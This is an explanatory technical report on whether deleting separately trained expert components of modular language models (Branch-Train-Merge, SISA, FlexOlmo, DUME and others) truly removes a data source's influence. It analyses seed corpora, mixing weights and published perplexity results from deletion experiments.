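# Whether excluding harmful text from a seed training corpus can guarantee that a language model later forgets it

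## What are seed corpora, expert models and forgetting?

A modular language model is a text-predicting program with separable parts, each trained on its own kind of text. One attraction of the design is that a developer can later delete a part and, with it, whatever that part learned. *Branch-Train-Merge* (Li, Gururangan and colleagues, 2022), from the University of Washington, the Allen Institute for AI and Meta AI, describes a simple way to build such models. It states that deleting a part guarantees forgetting if the seed corpus, the text used to train the shared starting model, contained nothing from the same source as that part's training text. Whether this guarantee holds depends on how training text gets into a model and on what counts as forgetting it.

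### How training text ends up in a model

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that turn text into a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). In training, a program runs billions of tokens through the model, compares each prediction with the token that actually came next, and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most other techniques in modern AI only harness what this process produces.

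Researchers score the result with perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a given text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate": look up the probability that the model gave each token in turn, take the negative natural logarithm of each, and average them. The average is the log-perplexity, and raising *e* to that power gives the perplexity. With made-up probabilities for "really", "like" and "chocolate":

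- 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 average to a log-perplexity of 1.39, so the perplexity is 4.
- 1/2, 1/4 and 1/64 average to a log-perplexity of 2.08, so the perplexity is 8.

A perplexity of 4 means that the model was, on average, as unsure as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. One badly predicted token at the end can double the figure. Frontier developers still use the measure. OpenAI reported log-perplexity for 13 of its models in November 2026. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated from those figures that log-perplexity had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the years before. Perplexity is always measured on a particular text, so researchers studying forgetting can measure it separately on court opinions and Reddit comments, and see whether it rises on one while staying the same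 on the other. It doesn't measure harm, though, because a model might predict hateful posts poorly and still write something hateful.

Most models learn by what *DEMIX Layers* (Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues, 2021) calls dense training, in which all the data update all the parameters. Each document changes a great many parameters very slightly, and the finished model contains no record of which document changed what, so nobody can remove a source from it by deleting a file. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) explains that a developer can treat the training set as a database and delete entries before training, but cannot treat the trained model the same way. The dependable remedy is to delete the entries and train a new model from scratch. This discards all the earlier training along with the unwanted part, and for large models it is often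 too expensive.

### Branch-Train-Merge

Li and colleagues mainly wanted to reduce the computing resources that training requires. Ordinary training of a large model keeps many processors in constant communication, because each must receive the others' updates. Their largest conventional baseline used 16 eight-processor machines at once, while their separate training never needed more than two at a time. Being able to delete parts of the model was a further benefit of keeping them separate.

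The recipe starts with a seed phase, in which the developer trains one model, the seed model, on the seed corpus. Three steps follow.

1. Branch: copy the seed model's parameters once for each domain.
2. Train: continue training each copy on its own domain, with no exchange between copies. Each copy becomes an expert.
3. Merge: place the experts in a common set. Nothing in their parameters changes at this point.

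A domain here means a source of text. Li and colleagues reused eight domains from Gururangan and colleagues, including US court opinions, medical papers, Amazon reviews and Reddit comments. They sorted documents by provenance label, which records where a text came from, not what it says. In a larger experiment, they used 64 domains in four batches. The later experts in that experiment began as weighted averages of earlier experts rather than as fresh copies of the seed model, so each started with something from every expert in its average.

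Suppose one of the domains is a parenting forum. Some of its posts are hate speech against an ethnic minority. Others pass on outdated medical advice, such as putting babies to sleep on their stomachs, which doctors once recommended and now warn against. Li and colleagues gave stale or harmful text of roughly this kind as a reason for deleting an expert. The developer trains an expert on the forum, then reconsiders and deletes that expert.

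One way to keep the forum out of the seed model is to have no seed model and start every expert from random numbers, but this works less well. At the largest size tested, 1.3 billion parameters per expert, which is small by present standards, the average perplexity over 16 test domains was 15.6 without a seed phase and 14.6 with one. The contents of the seed corpus mattered less than having one. In tests at the smallest size, a seed corpus drawn from all eight domains gave an average perplexity of 20.0. A seed corpus of only JavaScript code gave 22.0, still slightly better than the 22.7 of an ordinary model trained with the same amount of computation. It therefore seemed possible to leave a good deal out of the seed corpus with an acceptable loss of performance, which is part of what made the promise about forgetting attractive.

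### Putting the experts to work

Once the experts exist, somebody has to decide how they jointly produce text, and the choice affects what deletion means. Li and colleagues got their best results from an ensemble, in which every expert makes its own prediction and the system takes a weighted average of the probabilities:

$$p(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \sum_{j} p(x_t \mid x_{<t}, D=j)\; p(D=j \mid x_{<t})$$

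The first factor is the probability that expert *j* gives to the next token, given the text so far. The second is that expert's weight, the estimated probability that the text belongs to domain *j*, which rises when expert *j* has predicted the preceding tokens well. For example, an ensemble of the forum expert and an expert on medical papers might be completing the sentence "Put the baby to sleep on its". If the forum expert gives "stomach" a probability of 0.6, the medical expert gives it 0.1, and their weights are 0.75 and 0.25, the ensemble gives it 0.475. If the forum expert is deleted, the medical expert gets all the weight, and the probability drops only to 0.1 because the medical expert also predicts "stomach" some of the time.

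Running several models for every token is costly. Parameter averaging avoids the cost by merging the experts' weights themselves, number by number, into one model of the original size:

$$\theta = \sum_{i} w_i\,\theta_i$$

Here θᵢ stands for all the parameters of expert *i*, and *wᵢ* for its share. When shares were set by relevance to the target domain, the averaged model at the 1.3-billion size had a perplexity of 13.4 on the training domains, close to the ensemble's 13.0 and better than an ordinary model's 14.2. Equal shares did much worse, at 18.0. Averaging also fails without a seed phase. Experts that began from random numbers, even the same ones, averaged into models with perplexities in the thousands. An averaged model also has no separate forum expert to delete, so the developer has to go back to the separate experts, if they still exist, and average again without that one.

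A mixture of experts is mostly different from a set of separate expert models. It is a single network in which some layers contain many interchangeable blocks, called experts, and a small component called a router picks a few of them for each token. In the standard version, all the blocks train together on all the data, so no block corresponds to an identifiable source. In the *EMO* (2026) experiments, when researchers restricted standard models to a subset of their experts, performance broke down even on a narrow range of tasks. In 2021, the year before Branch-Train-Merge, Gururangan and colleagues tried an intermediate design, with one block per domain in each expert layer and the rest of the network shared. They could switch off a domain's blocks, and they gave hate speech as an example of why someone might want to. But they said that removing the blocks did not guarantee forgetting, because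 every domain had helped train the shared parts. Branch-Train-Merge avoided this problem by making each expert a complete model.

The guarantee comes from the 2022 recipe, which leading researchers no longer use to build modular models and which had become a baseline by 2025. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) combines separately trained experts in a mixture of experts, and it outperformed Branch-Train-Merge by about 10% on average over 31 tasks. Each data owner trains a block alongside a frozen public model, so private text never alters the shared parts, and Shi, Bhagia and colleagues also promise that removing a block completely removes its data. *Train Separately, Merge Together* (2026) found that freezing does not suit post-training, the later stage that turns a raw predictor into a usable assistant. Its expert for operating software tools scored 20.3 on tool use with the shared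 layers frozen and 46.4 with them unfrozen. But once a domain's text has altered a shared layer, deleting that domain's block does not undo the change unless the developer also rebuilds the layer.

### What Li and colleagues claimed

Li and colleagues claim three times in their 2022 paper that removing an expert makes the model forget that expert's data, but they state the necessary condition only twice. In the introduction, they write that deleting an expert lets the model forget a domain as long as the seed phase did not include it. They omit this condition when they define the design, saying that removing an expert ensures its data will never influence later predictions. They restore it in the analysis of their experiments, where they write that removal "guarantees that that domain will be forgotten" if the seed corpus did not include that domain's data. The condition matters because each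 expert starts as a copy of the seed model, so if the seed corpus included a domain, every expert starts with weights trained on it.

According to a footnote to that sentence, the effect of removing a domain may depend on how much it overlaps with the others. The paper leaves to future work whether domains must be kept disjoint. It then suggests that carefully curating the seed corpus and the domain data, for instance to avoid including harmful language, might give "even stronger guarantees".

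The guarantee applies to a domain, which is defined by the source of its documents. A developer with accurate provenance labels can keep the parenting forum out of the seed corpus by checking each document's origin and dropping those from the forum. But keeping harmful language out requires judging what documents say, wherever they come from, which provenance labels can't settle. Li and colleagues more or less concede this in their limitations section, where they note that coarse provenance labels make toxic language hard to identify and that experts trained on web text may produce harmful output anyway.

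### Three things "forgetting" can mean

Bogen and colleagues distinguish removing training text from suppressing outputs, and distinguish both from the patterns a model learns across many documents. Under these distinctions, there are three answers to whether the model has forgotten the forum after the developer deletes the forum expert.

Data-level forgetting holds if the remaining model could have been produced without the forum's posts. The natural comparison is with a reference model trained from scratch on everything else. The two models need not match exactly, because training involves chance and even two runs on identical data give different models.

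Knowledge-level forgetting means that the model can no longer state or use the information, whatever text it came from. Deleting the forum posts may not make the model forget the advice about babies, because old childcare manuals and newspaper columns say the same. Bogen and colleagues give an example from image generation. CommonCanvas was trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences, yet it can draw something very like Mickey Mouse because those pictures include people's own photographs from places such as Disney World.

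Behaviour-level forgetting means that the model no longer produces the harmful kind of output, such as abuse of the minority or advice to parents to lay their baby face down. A developer can partly achieve this by filtering the outputs, even while every trace of the forum stays in the parameters. Conversely, a model that never trained on the forum may still write abuse if a user pastes some in and asks for more.

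Which sense of forgetting matters depends on the sort of post. For the hate speech, behaviour is most of what matters. For the medical advice, it is not obvious that anyone should want knowledge-level forgetting at all, because a model with no trace of the old recommendation could not explain to a grandparent why doctors dropped it. Shi and colleagues point out that even toxic text is useful to a system that detects toxicity, and they would rather switch it on for that purpose and off for the general public.

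Which sense matters also depends on who is asking. A regulator enforcing a right to erasure, such as the one in Article 17 of the EU's data protection regulation, cares first about the data level. If the complaint is that a company used somebody's posts without consent, it may not matter that the model can still infer similar things from text it was allowed to use. Whether Article 17 applies to trained models is still disputed. A regulator worried about weapons or abuse would focus on a different level. The developer has most reason to care about the knowledge level, particularly before publishing a model's weights, because anyone who downloads them can run the model without its output filter. A parent asking how to put a baby to bed cares about the model's behaviour, not which document a bad answer came from.

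Read strictly, Li and colleagues' guarantee applies at the data level, but the harmful text they hoped to remove is mostly a concern at the other two levels.

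## When does deleting an expert remove all influence of its training text?

Deleting an expert removes all influence of its training text only if nobody used that text, directly or indirectly, to produce anything that remains. Li and colleagues do not write out a proof that their recipe achieves this, but a short one follows from the recipe. Each step of that proof depends on something that a developer can get wrong.

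### The argument step by step

Let *D*_seed be the seed corpus, θ_seed the seed model's parameters and *Dᵢ* the text of domain *i*. Further training on *Dᵢ* gives expert *i*:

$$\theta_i = \mathrm{Train}\big(\theta_{\text{seed}}(D_{\text{seed}}),\; D_i\big)$$

Each run of Train involves some chance, such as the order of the documents. Li and colleagues also carried over the optimizer's saved state (running figures that affect the size of each adjustment) from the seed phase to the experts, but that state depends only on *D*_seed too. If the parenting forum is domain *j*, deleting its expert leaves the set

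$$E_{-j} = \{\theta_i : i \neq j\}$$

The formula for each surviving expert includes only *D*_seed and that expert's own domain. So if *D*_seed contains none of the forum's posts, a developer who had never collected them could have run the same recipe on the other domains and got the same experts, apart from the chance differences between any two runs. Data-level forgetting is therefore exact, meaning that the forum has no influence on the surviving experts, not just an influence too small to detect.

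The comparison is with a model built by the same modular recipe without the forum's text, not with one conventional model trained on everything else. *Dⱼ* means the specific documents in the forum's file, so if somebody reposted one of them on a news site, the copy stays in another expert's training text and the proof does not cover it.

### An older method with the same logic

The idea predates Branch-Train-Merge. In *Machine Unlearning* (2019), Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues defined unlearning strictly: training on some data and then unlearning it must produce the same probability distribution of models as training without that data. They then proposed SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced, aggregated), which *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* (2022) classes as exact unlearning.

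In SISA, the developer splits the training set at random into shards, trains a separate model on each and combines their predictions by vote. The models share no information during training, so a data point affects only the model whose shard contains it, and the developer can remove the point by retraining that model alone. Slicing shortens the retraining. The developer trains each model on growing portions of its shard and saves a copy of the model before adding each new portion, so retraining can start from the last copy that predates the unwanted point.

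With 20 shards of 50 slices each, Bourtoule and colleagues processed eight deletion requests on a simple dataset 4.63 times faster than by retraining from scratch, and lost less than 2 percentage points of accuracy. On ImageNet, a much harder image-recognition task, their method was only 1.36 times faster and accuracy fell by 19.45 points, largely because each model had too little data to learn from. Starting each model from one already trained on other data (transfer learning) reduced the accuracy loss to about 2 points.

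Starting from a pretrained model serves the same purpose as a seed phase, and in both cases the proof no longer covers the text used to train the starting model. Bourtoule and colleagues raised this problem when they criticised another method for pretraining on public data "for which no guarantees are provided".

The methods differ mainly in how they divide the data. SISA's random shards suit a developer who cannot predict which points people will want removed, but they work badly for language models. When Li and colleagues trained eight experts on random splits instead of domains, average perplexity at the largest size was 18.9, against 14.6 with domains. Domain experts also let the developer remove a whole source by deleting its expert, without retraining anything. To remove one forum member's posts, the developer has to retrain the forum expert from the seed model without those posts,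 as SISA does with an affected shard. In Li and colleagues' main set-up, the seed phase used half the computation and eight experts shared the other half, so this retraining would take about a sixteenth of the original computation.

### Five conditions

The proof goes through if all of the following are true.

1. The seed corpus contained none of the text.
2. Training on the text changed no parameters that other experts use.
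3. No surviving expert descends from the deleted one, by starting as a copy of it or as an average that included it.
4. Nobody used the text, or the expert, to set the mixing weights, the router or any other design choice that remains in force.
5. After the merge, nobody trained the surviving parts on the text, on the expert's outputs or jointly with the expert.

Li and colleagues mention only the seed corpus as a source of influence that remains after an expert is deleted. Their best-performing seed corpus pools text from all eight domains, so deleting an expert cannot remove all influence of its domain's text. The JavaScript seed avoids this problem for all eight domains, at least judging by source, but raises perplexity by two points. Shared parameters can also preserve a domain's influence. Branch-Train-Merge experts have no parameters in common, but in the earlier design by Gururangan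 and colleagues, every domain trained the shared layers.

Mixing weights are easier to overlook. An ensemble relies partly on a prior, a standing estimate of each expert's relevance, which Li and colleagues computed from 100 sample sequences and then fixed. For each sequence the weights must add up to 1, so an expert that predicts a sequence well takes weight from the others. Suppose there are just two sequences, which count equally, and three experts:

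| | Forum | Medical | News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on sequence 1 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Weight on sequence 2 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Average | 0.40 | 0.175 | 0.425 |

If the developer deletes the forum expert and only rescales the other two averages to add up to 1, the medical expert gets 0.29 and the news expert 0.71. But without a forum expert, their weights on the first sequence would have been 0.75 and 0.25, and their averages 0.475 and 0.525. The rescaled prior for the medical expert is too low because the forum expert's weight on the first sequence reduced the medical expert's average. Recomputing the prior only requires running the surviving experts on some sample text, so the developer has little reason to leave this trace in place.

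A trained mixing component takes more work to repair. Bourtoule and colleagues tried a controller that learned which of their models to rely on for a given input. They abandoned it because it improved accuracy only modestly and would have needed retraining whenever someone withdrew data it was trained on.

Training text can also influence design choices. Before building their 64-expert model, Li and colleagues compared different sizes of seed phase using experts trained on the first eight domains, and chose to start from experts that had spent 75% of their training in the seed phase. Text from those eight domains therefore influenced the 75% figure, though nobody could reconstruct a forum post from it. Bourtoule and colleagues' definition disregards this influence because it compares two runs of the same procedure with the same settings. That seems sensible, but it means "all influence" covers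 only influence on the parameters.

The decision to delete an expert can itself leave some of its influence behind. *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (Gupta, Jung and colleagues, 2021) showed that SISA's guarantee holds only if people choose what to delete independently of what they learn from the trained models. The same reasoning applies to experts. For example, a developer might test eight experts for abusive output and delete the worst, which happens to be the forum expert. The other seven were kept because they scored better than the forum expert, partly by chance, and a developer who had never had the forum text would not have selected them this way. The paper used this effect to attack SISA successfully on three image datasets, although adding a small amount of noise defeated the attack. The effect hardly matters to someone worried about hate speech, because the selection shows how the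 remaining experts compared with the forum expert but doesn't restore any of the posts.

Training after the merge matters much more. In distillation, a developer trains one model to imitate another's outputs, so the remaining experts can learn what the forum expert learned without processing any forum posts. Joint training on harmless text can have a similar effect. If the forum expert is active while the developer fine-tunes the whole system on news articles, its contribution to each prediction affects how every other part is adjusted.

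### Experts that descend from other experts

Branch-Train-Merge allows a developer to start a new expert from an average of existing ones, which saves training time. Suppose that expert C starts as 60% of expert A and 40% of expert B:

$$\theta_C^{\text{start}} = 0.6\,\theta_A + 0.4\,\theta_B$$

Suppose a parameter is 2.0 in A and 0.5 in B, and starts at 1.4 in C. Training on C's own domain then moves it halfway to 3.0, to 2.2. If the developer now deletes A, the parameter in C stays at 2.2. Had A never existed, C would have started from B alone, at 0.5, and the same training would have moved the parameter to 1.75.

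Reversing the averaging removes A's influence only if C has not yet been trained. At that point, subtracting 0.6 × 2.0 from 1.4 and dividing by 0.4 gives 0.5, which is B's value. After C's training, the same calculation turns 2.2 into 2.5, which is further from 1.75 than 2.2 was. It fails because the adjustments made during training depended on the starting point, which A had helped to set. The exact remedy is to restart C without A and retrain it, along with every expert that descends from C. If a fourth expert starts as half B and half C, for instance, A contributes 30% of its starting point through C. SISA's slices have the same structure, which is why removing a point from an early slice means repeating all the training after it.

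Li and colleagues' 64-expert model appears to have this problem. They did not test for it, but the procedure they describe implies it. They trained the seed model on the first eight domains pooled, and then trained an expert on each domain. They added the other 56 experts in three batches, starting each new expert from a weighted average of the experts in all earlier batches.

What deletion achieves therefore depends on when a domain joined:

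- The first eight domains, which include Reddit comments and US court opinions, were in the seed corpus. Every one of the 64 experts descends from a model trained on them, so deleting the Reddit expert does not remove Reddit.
- Domains in the second and third batches were not in the seed corpus, at least by source, but later experts may descend from theirs.
- Only the experts in the fourth and largest batch have no descendants, so these are the only ones that a developer can delete cleanly.

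Li and colleagues describe each expert as "fully independent of all others". Each expert does train independently once it exists, but its initial parameters are not independent of the other experts.

Many of the inherited shares may be tiny. The starting weights reflected how relevant each existing expert was to the new domain, and Li and colleagues found that such weights concentrate on a few experts. For tweets about COVID-19, for example, the weights were 0.48 for the Twitter expert, 0.29 for one trained on news from 2021, and only 0.05 for the third-highest, Hacker News. A developer who kept the starting weights could use them to decide which descendants to retrain first, though a small share is still not zero. Retraining would take 40 GPU-hours for each descendant in the third batch and 20 for each in the fourth, out of 2,565 for the whole model. Removing one of the first eight domains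 would mean starting again from the seed.

### Why an averaged model has to be rebuilt

Since an averaged model has no separate forum expert to delete, a developer has to undo the merge or repeat it. With equal shares, undoing it is possible in principle. Fanì and Ersoy (2026), in *Training-Free Dynamic Upcycling of Expert Language Models*, give the formula for taking expert *j* out of an equal average of *n* experts:

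$$\bar\theta_{\text{new}} = \frac{n\,\bar\theta - \theta_j}{n-1}$$

If a parameter has the values 2, 4 and 9 in three experts, its average is 5. Removing the expert with the 9 gives (3 × 5 − 9) / 2 = 3, the average of 2 and 4. The developer needs an intact copy of the unwanted expert for this subtraction, and rounding in the stored numbers may make the result very slightly off.

Shares set by relevance worked much better for Li and colleagues, but they are harder to undo. Subtracting the forum expert leaves the remaining experts in proportions that still depend on it, as in the example of the forum, medical and news experts. It is simpler to compute new shares using only the remaining experts and average those experts again, which requires no training. Neither approach works if the developer has already fine-tuned the averaged model, because that training began from parameters that included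 the forum expert. The developer would then have to rebuild the average and repeat the fine-tuning.

### Branch-Train-MiX

Sukhbaatar, Golovneva and colleagues (2024), in *Branch-Train-MiX*, wanted a single network that developers could fine-tune further, for instance with human feedback, which they considered impossible with a set of separate experts. They trained copies of Llama-2 7B, a general model from Meta, on mathematics, code and Wikipedia, then combined these three experts and the original model into a mixture of experts. They kept each model's feedforward layers, which process one token at a time, as separate blocks. They averaged all other parameters, including those in the attention layers, which relate tokens to one another.

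Up to this point, a developer could still remove the mathematics expert by repeating the merge without it. But Sukhbaatar and colleagues then trained the whole network on all the data sources together for another 80 billion tokens, so mathematical text helped adjust the router, the attention layers and potentially the code block. Deleting the mathematics block would leave those changes in place. To remove the text's influence fully, the developer would have to merge the separate experts again without the mathematics expert and repeat the joint training without the mathematical text. Every deletion would require another joint training phase, using nearly a fifth as many tokens as the 453 billion used to train the three experts.

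Deleting an expert also doesn't remove what the seed model had already learned. Llama-2 7B solved 12.8% of a standard set of programming problems before the code expert existed, so its pretraining text must have included code. In one variant, Sukhbaatar and colleagues split the experts' feedforward layers and built each block from pieces of all of them, so a developer cannot remove one expert by deleting a block. They were trying to improve performance, not to make experts removable, and their model beat Branch-Train-Merge on every task.

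### FlexOlmo

Shi and colleagues designed FlexOlmo so that data owners can remove their contributions. Each owner takes a copy of the public model's feedforward block and trains it beside the frozen public model, along with a row of numbers for the router, without any other owner's block present. No owner's block is derived from another's, and an owner opts out by withdrawing their block and row.

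Training the experts next to a frozen common model also taught them to work together, despite their strict separation. In a test with four experts, the average score was 46.7 with this coordinated training and 38.8 without it.

Whether deletion removes all influence then depends on the public model, which serves as the seed. Shi and colleagues built its training corpus from general web text and used a classifier to remove news and creative writing, which became two of their seven simulated private datasets. Deleting the news expert therefore removes all influence of an owner's articles only if the classifier caught every copy of them in the web text.

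An optional step makes the condition on mixing harder to meet. After the merge, developers can tune the router on public documents that resemble each owner's private data. They train a classifier to distinguish the private text from public text, then use it to select the public documents most similar to the private text. The tuning adjusts every owner's row while every block is active. If one owner then leaves, the remaining rows still reflect a selection made with that owner's text and are still adapted to the removed block.

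This trace is small. The router has about a million parameters (eight blocks, 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per row), out of 37 billion in the whole model. The trace is also easy to avoid. Skipping the step lowered the full eight-block model's average score from 52.4 to 51.3. Repeating it without the departed owner's text would take up to 5 billion tokens, compared with the trillion used to train the public model. A developer who promises complete removal should either skip the step or repeat it without that text.

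### Dynamic upcycling

Fanì and Ersoy's method, DUME (short for Dynamic Upcycling MoE), builds a mixture of experts from finished expert models with no further training. Like Branch-Train-MiX, it keeps the feedforward layers as separate blocks and averages the rest. The difference is in the router, which DUME calculates directly with ridge regression, a standard way of fitting a linear rule. For each layer, the method passes sample text from every domain through the network and records two running totals. One, *A*, summarises the internal representations of the tokens. The other, *b*, has a column for each domain and records which representations came from which domain. The router's weights are then

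$$W = (A + \lambda I)^{-1}\, b, \qquad A = \sum_d A_d$$

where *A_d* is domain *d*'s contribution, *I* is the identity matrix and λ is a small constant that keeps the solution stable. (DUME then rescales each column to the same length.) Because the totals are sums, a developer can subtract the forum's contribution to *A*, drop its column from *b* and solve again. The forum then has no direct part in the router.

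Deleting an expert leaves its share in the averaged layers unless the developer also updates the average to take that share out. Fanì and Ersoy tested both keeping the old average and updating it, and they recommend updating it only when perfect unlearning is required.

Updating the average also affects the router. The surviving domains' contributions to *A* and *b* came from text that had passed through the old averaged layers, which included the forum expert. Fanì and Ersoy say that developers can either store these contributions or recompute them. Since stored contributions would still reflect the forum expert, exact removal requires recomputing them whenever the averaged layers change. Recomputing takes very little data. In one test, 20 samples per domain gave an average score of 95.0 and 820 gave 95.7, on a scale where 100 matches each specialist on its own subject.

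A neater solution is to train only the feedforward layers of each expert and leave everything else as it was in the seed model, so there is no average to undo. DUME also sends each domain's sample text only through that domain's own blocks when it collects the totals. The remaining contributions therefore never depended on the forum expert, and subtracting the forum's contribution is enough. In Fanì and Ersoy's language-modelling tests, freezing the other layers raised the average score from 96.7 to 98.5 with small models and lowered it only slightly, from 92.7 to 92.6, with larger ones. *Train Separately, Merge Together* reports that freezing did much more damage when training a model to operate software tools, so it may not suit every kind of expert.

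More elaborate merging methods are harder to reverse. TIES merging, for example, discards small parameter changes and resolves conflicts where experts changed a parameter in opposite directions. The forum expert may have affected which of the other experts' changes were kept, and subtracting its parameters cannot restore the discarded ones. The developer would have to merge the remaining experts again. Combined with DUME, TIES did better than simple averaging with the small models (99.0 against 96.7) and slightly worse with the larger ones (93.3 against 93.7), so choosing simple averaging, which is reversible, need not reduce performance much.

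Fanì and Ersoy also tried a version called DUME+, which afterwards fine-tunes the routers on all the domains. This extra training breaks the condition on mixing. It clearly helped in only one of four settings, the one with the largest models, where the score rose from 104.0 to 109.8.

The DUME paper states that its method can remove an expert's contributions as if the expert had never been included. This is true of the expert, but the training text's influence may remain in the base model. The paper's reasoning tests used ready-made experts built on Llama 3 and Gemma 2, general models from Meta and Google. If the pretraining text for those models included a domain, no operation on the experts will remove that domain's influence.

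The table below compares the designs on the five conditions. "By source" means provenance labels kept the domain's own documents out of the seed corpus, though copies may exist elsewhere.

| Design | Seed lacks the text | Shared parameters unaffected | No surviving descendants | Mixing unaffected | No later joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SISA from a random start, with voting | Yes (no seed) | Yes | Yes, after retraining the affected model | Yes | Yes |
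| Branch-Train-Merge, one round of experts | Depends on the seed corpus | Yes | Yes | Yes, if recomputed | Yes |
| 64-expert model, first eight domains | No | Yes | No | Yes, if recomputed | Yes |
| 64-expert model, second and third batches | By source | Yes | Not assured | Yes, if recomputed | Yes |
| 64-expert model, fourth batch | By source | Yes | Yes | Yes, if recomputed | Yes |
| Branch-Train-MiX | No for code; doubtful for the rest | No | No, after joint training | No | No |
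| FlexOlmo without router tuning | Depends on the public corpus | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| FlexOlmo with router tuning | Depends on the public corpus | Yes | Yes | No, unless repeated | Router only |
| DUME with simple averaging | Depends on the base model | Yes, if re-averaged | Yes | Yes, if recomputed | Yes |
| DUME+ | Depends on the base model | Yes, if re-averaged | Yes | No, unless repeated | Router only |

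## What happened when researchers deleted experts?

Two early experiments measured how much worse a model predicts a domain's text after that domain's expert is removed. Gururangan and colleagues ran one in 2021 on DEMix (short for domain expert mixture), their design with shared layers, and Li and colleagues ran the other in 2022 on Branch-Train-Merge. The teams shared several members, and both tested deletion only at their smallest size, with 125 million active parameters per expert, which was very small even then.

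### How DEMix divides a model

DEMix replaces every feedforward layer of a language model with eight parallel blocks, one per domain. During training, each document goes through the blocks that match its provenance label. A court opinion passes through the legal block in each layer, so training on it changes the legal blocks and the shared parts but no other domain's blocks. The shared parts are mainly the attention layers and the embeddings, the numbers that represent each token as it enters the model. The team also tried sharing some of the feedforward layers, but this made predictions worse in preliminary tests.

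The model has 125 million parameters with one block per layer and 512 million with all eight. By subtraction, each domain's expert has about 55 million parameters and the shared parts have about 70 million. The shared parameters learned from all eight domains and make up more than half of those that process each token. This is why Gururangan and colleagues offered no guarantee of forgetting.

In the deletion tests, the researchers set the experts' mixing weights using 100 sequences (about 100,000 tokens) of held-out text from the domain being tested. After deleting the Reddit expert, for example, they used Reddit text to find the best mixture of the other seven. The model would probably predict Reddit text somewhat worse in ordinary use, because a user who types a single question doesn't supply such a sample.

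### Deletion compared with retraining

For each domain, Gururangan and colleagues measured perplexity with all experts active, with that domain's expert switched off, and with a reference model retrained from scratch without the domain. The last column below is the rise in perplexity from switching off the expert divided by the rise from never training on the domain.

| Domain | All experts | Expert deleted | Retrained without domain | Share of gap covered |
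|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newswire sentences | 13.7 | 25.5 | 30.4 | 71% |
| Computer science papers | 15.7 | 22.4 | 25.4 | 69% |
| Court opinions | 8.9 | 20.9 | 22.7 | 87% |
| Medical papers | 12.4 | 18.6 | 21.9 | 65% |
| WebText (web pages) | 20.9 | 27.3 | 25.4 | 142% |
| RealNews (news articles) | 18.9 | 26.7 | 25.0 | 128% |
| Reddit comments | 34.4 | 47.8 | 51.3 | 79% |
| Amazon reviews | 20.5 | 39.0 | 43.0 | 82% |
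| Average | 18.2 | 28.5 | 30.6 | 83% |

On average, deleting the expert raised perplexity by 10.3 points, while leaving the domain out of training from the start raised it by 12.4. Deletion therefore produced about 83% of the increase that leaving the domain out did. The 2.1-point difference is roughly what we would expect if the shared layers had kept some of what they learned from the deleted domain. The averages fit Gururangan and colleagues' conjecture that most domain-specific learning happens in the experts.

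The 83% figure is rough, though. Averaging log-perplexities instead gives 87%, and leaving out WebText and RealNews gives 77%. After researchers deleted the medical expert, the model kept about a third of the advantage on medical papers that it had gained by training on them.

WebText and RealNews are odd because the model with the deleted expert predicted them worse than a model that had never trained on them. Deletion can't remove more than all of a domain's influence, so something besides forgetting must have raised the perplexity. One likely reason is that the shared layers had adapted to working with the deleted expert, which the retrained model's layers had never done. Both domains also resemble several of the others, so the retrained model could predict them fairly well. That left a gap of only 4.5 points for WebText and 6.1 for RealNews, which a modest disturbance could exceed.

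Chance may also have contributed. When Li and colleagues trained the same size of DEMix model eight times from different random starting points, its average perplexity with all experts active had a standard deviation of 0.82. The overshoots were 1.9 points for WebText and 1.7 for RealNews.

The reference model also had a flaw. The team's computing cluster allotted processors in groups of eight, so a retrained model needed eight experts, and the team trained the eighth on out-of-copyright books from Project Gutenberg. Because the reference model had trained on a large quantity of old books as well as the other seven domains, the comparison is not purely between deleting a domain and never having had it.

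This substitution could bias the result in either direction. In another experiment, the team added a Gutenberg expert to the full model, and their procedure identified the WebText expert as the most similar existing one. If training on books also helped the retrained model predict web pages, its perplexity on those pages was too low, and deletion looks more complete than it was. For Amazon reviews, training the shared layers on books may have been mostly wasted, which would make deletion look less complete than it was.

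### Changing the seed corpus

Branch-Train-Merge experts share no layers, so a deleted domain could still affect the others mainly through the seed model. Li and colleagues trained five versions of their model, each with half its training on a different seed corpus. One corpus pooled all eight domains. The others were Wikipedia, C4 (a cleaned-up crawl of the public web), posts from the programming site StackOverflow, and JavaScript code. They then trained the usual eight experts from each seed model, removed each domain's expert in turn, and measured perplexity on that domain.

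| Seed corpus | All experts | Expert deleted | Rise | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eight domains | 17.2 | 26.6 | 9.4 | 1.55 |
| Wikipedia | 17.7 | 29.6 | 11.9 | 1.67 |
| C4 | 17.9 | 29.7 | 11.8 | 1.66 |
| StackOverflow | 18.4 | 31.1 | 12.7 | 1.69 |
| JavaScript | 19.2 | 32.8 | 13.6 | 1.71 |

Deleting a domain's expert raised perplexity by more than half, even when the seed corpus had included that domain. Li and colleagues concluded that deletion could reduce a domain's influence largely regardless of the choice of seed. However, deletion cannot remove that influence entirely when the pooled seed corpus includes the domain.

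The perplexity ratios are nearly the same for the four outside corpora, between 1.66 and 1.71, and noticeably lower for the pooled seed. The rise in points is larger with the JavaScript seed than with Wikipedia, 13.6 against 11.9, but the JavaScript version started from a higher perplexity, which the ratios correct for. Keeping the eight domains' own files out of the seed corpus made a visible difference, but the choice of outside corpus made little.

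### What a clean seed costs

The corpora least like the eight domains also gave the worst models. An ordinary model trained with the same amount of computation had a perplexity of 19.8 on these domains. The pooled seed lowered this by 2.6 points, Wikipedia by 2.1 and JavaScript by 0.6. Wikipedia therefore kept about four-fifths of the pooled seed's improvement, and JavaScript less than a quarter.

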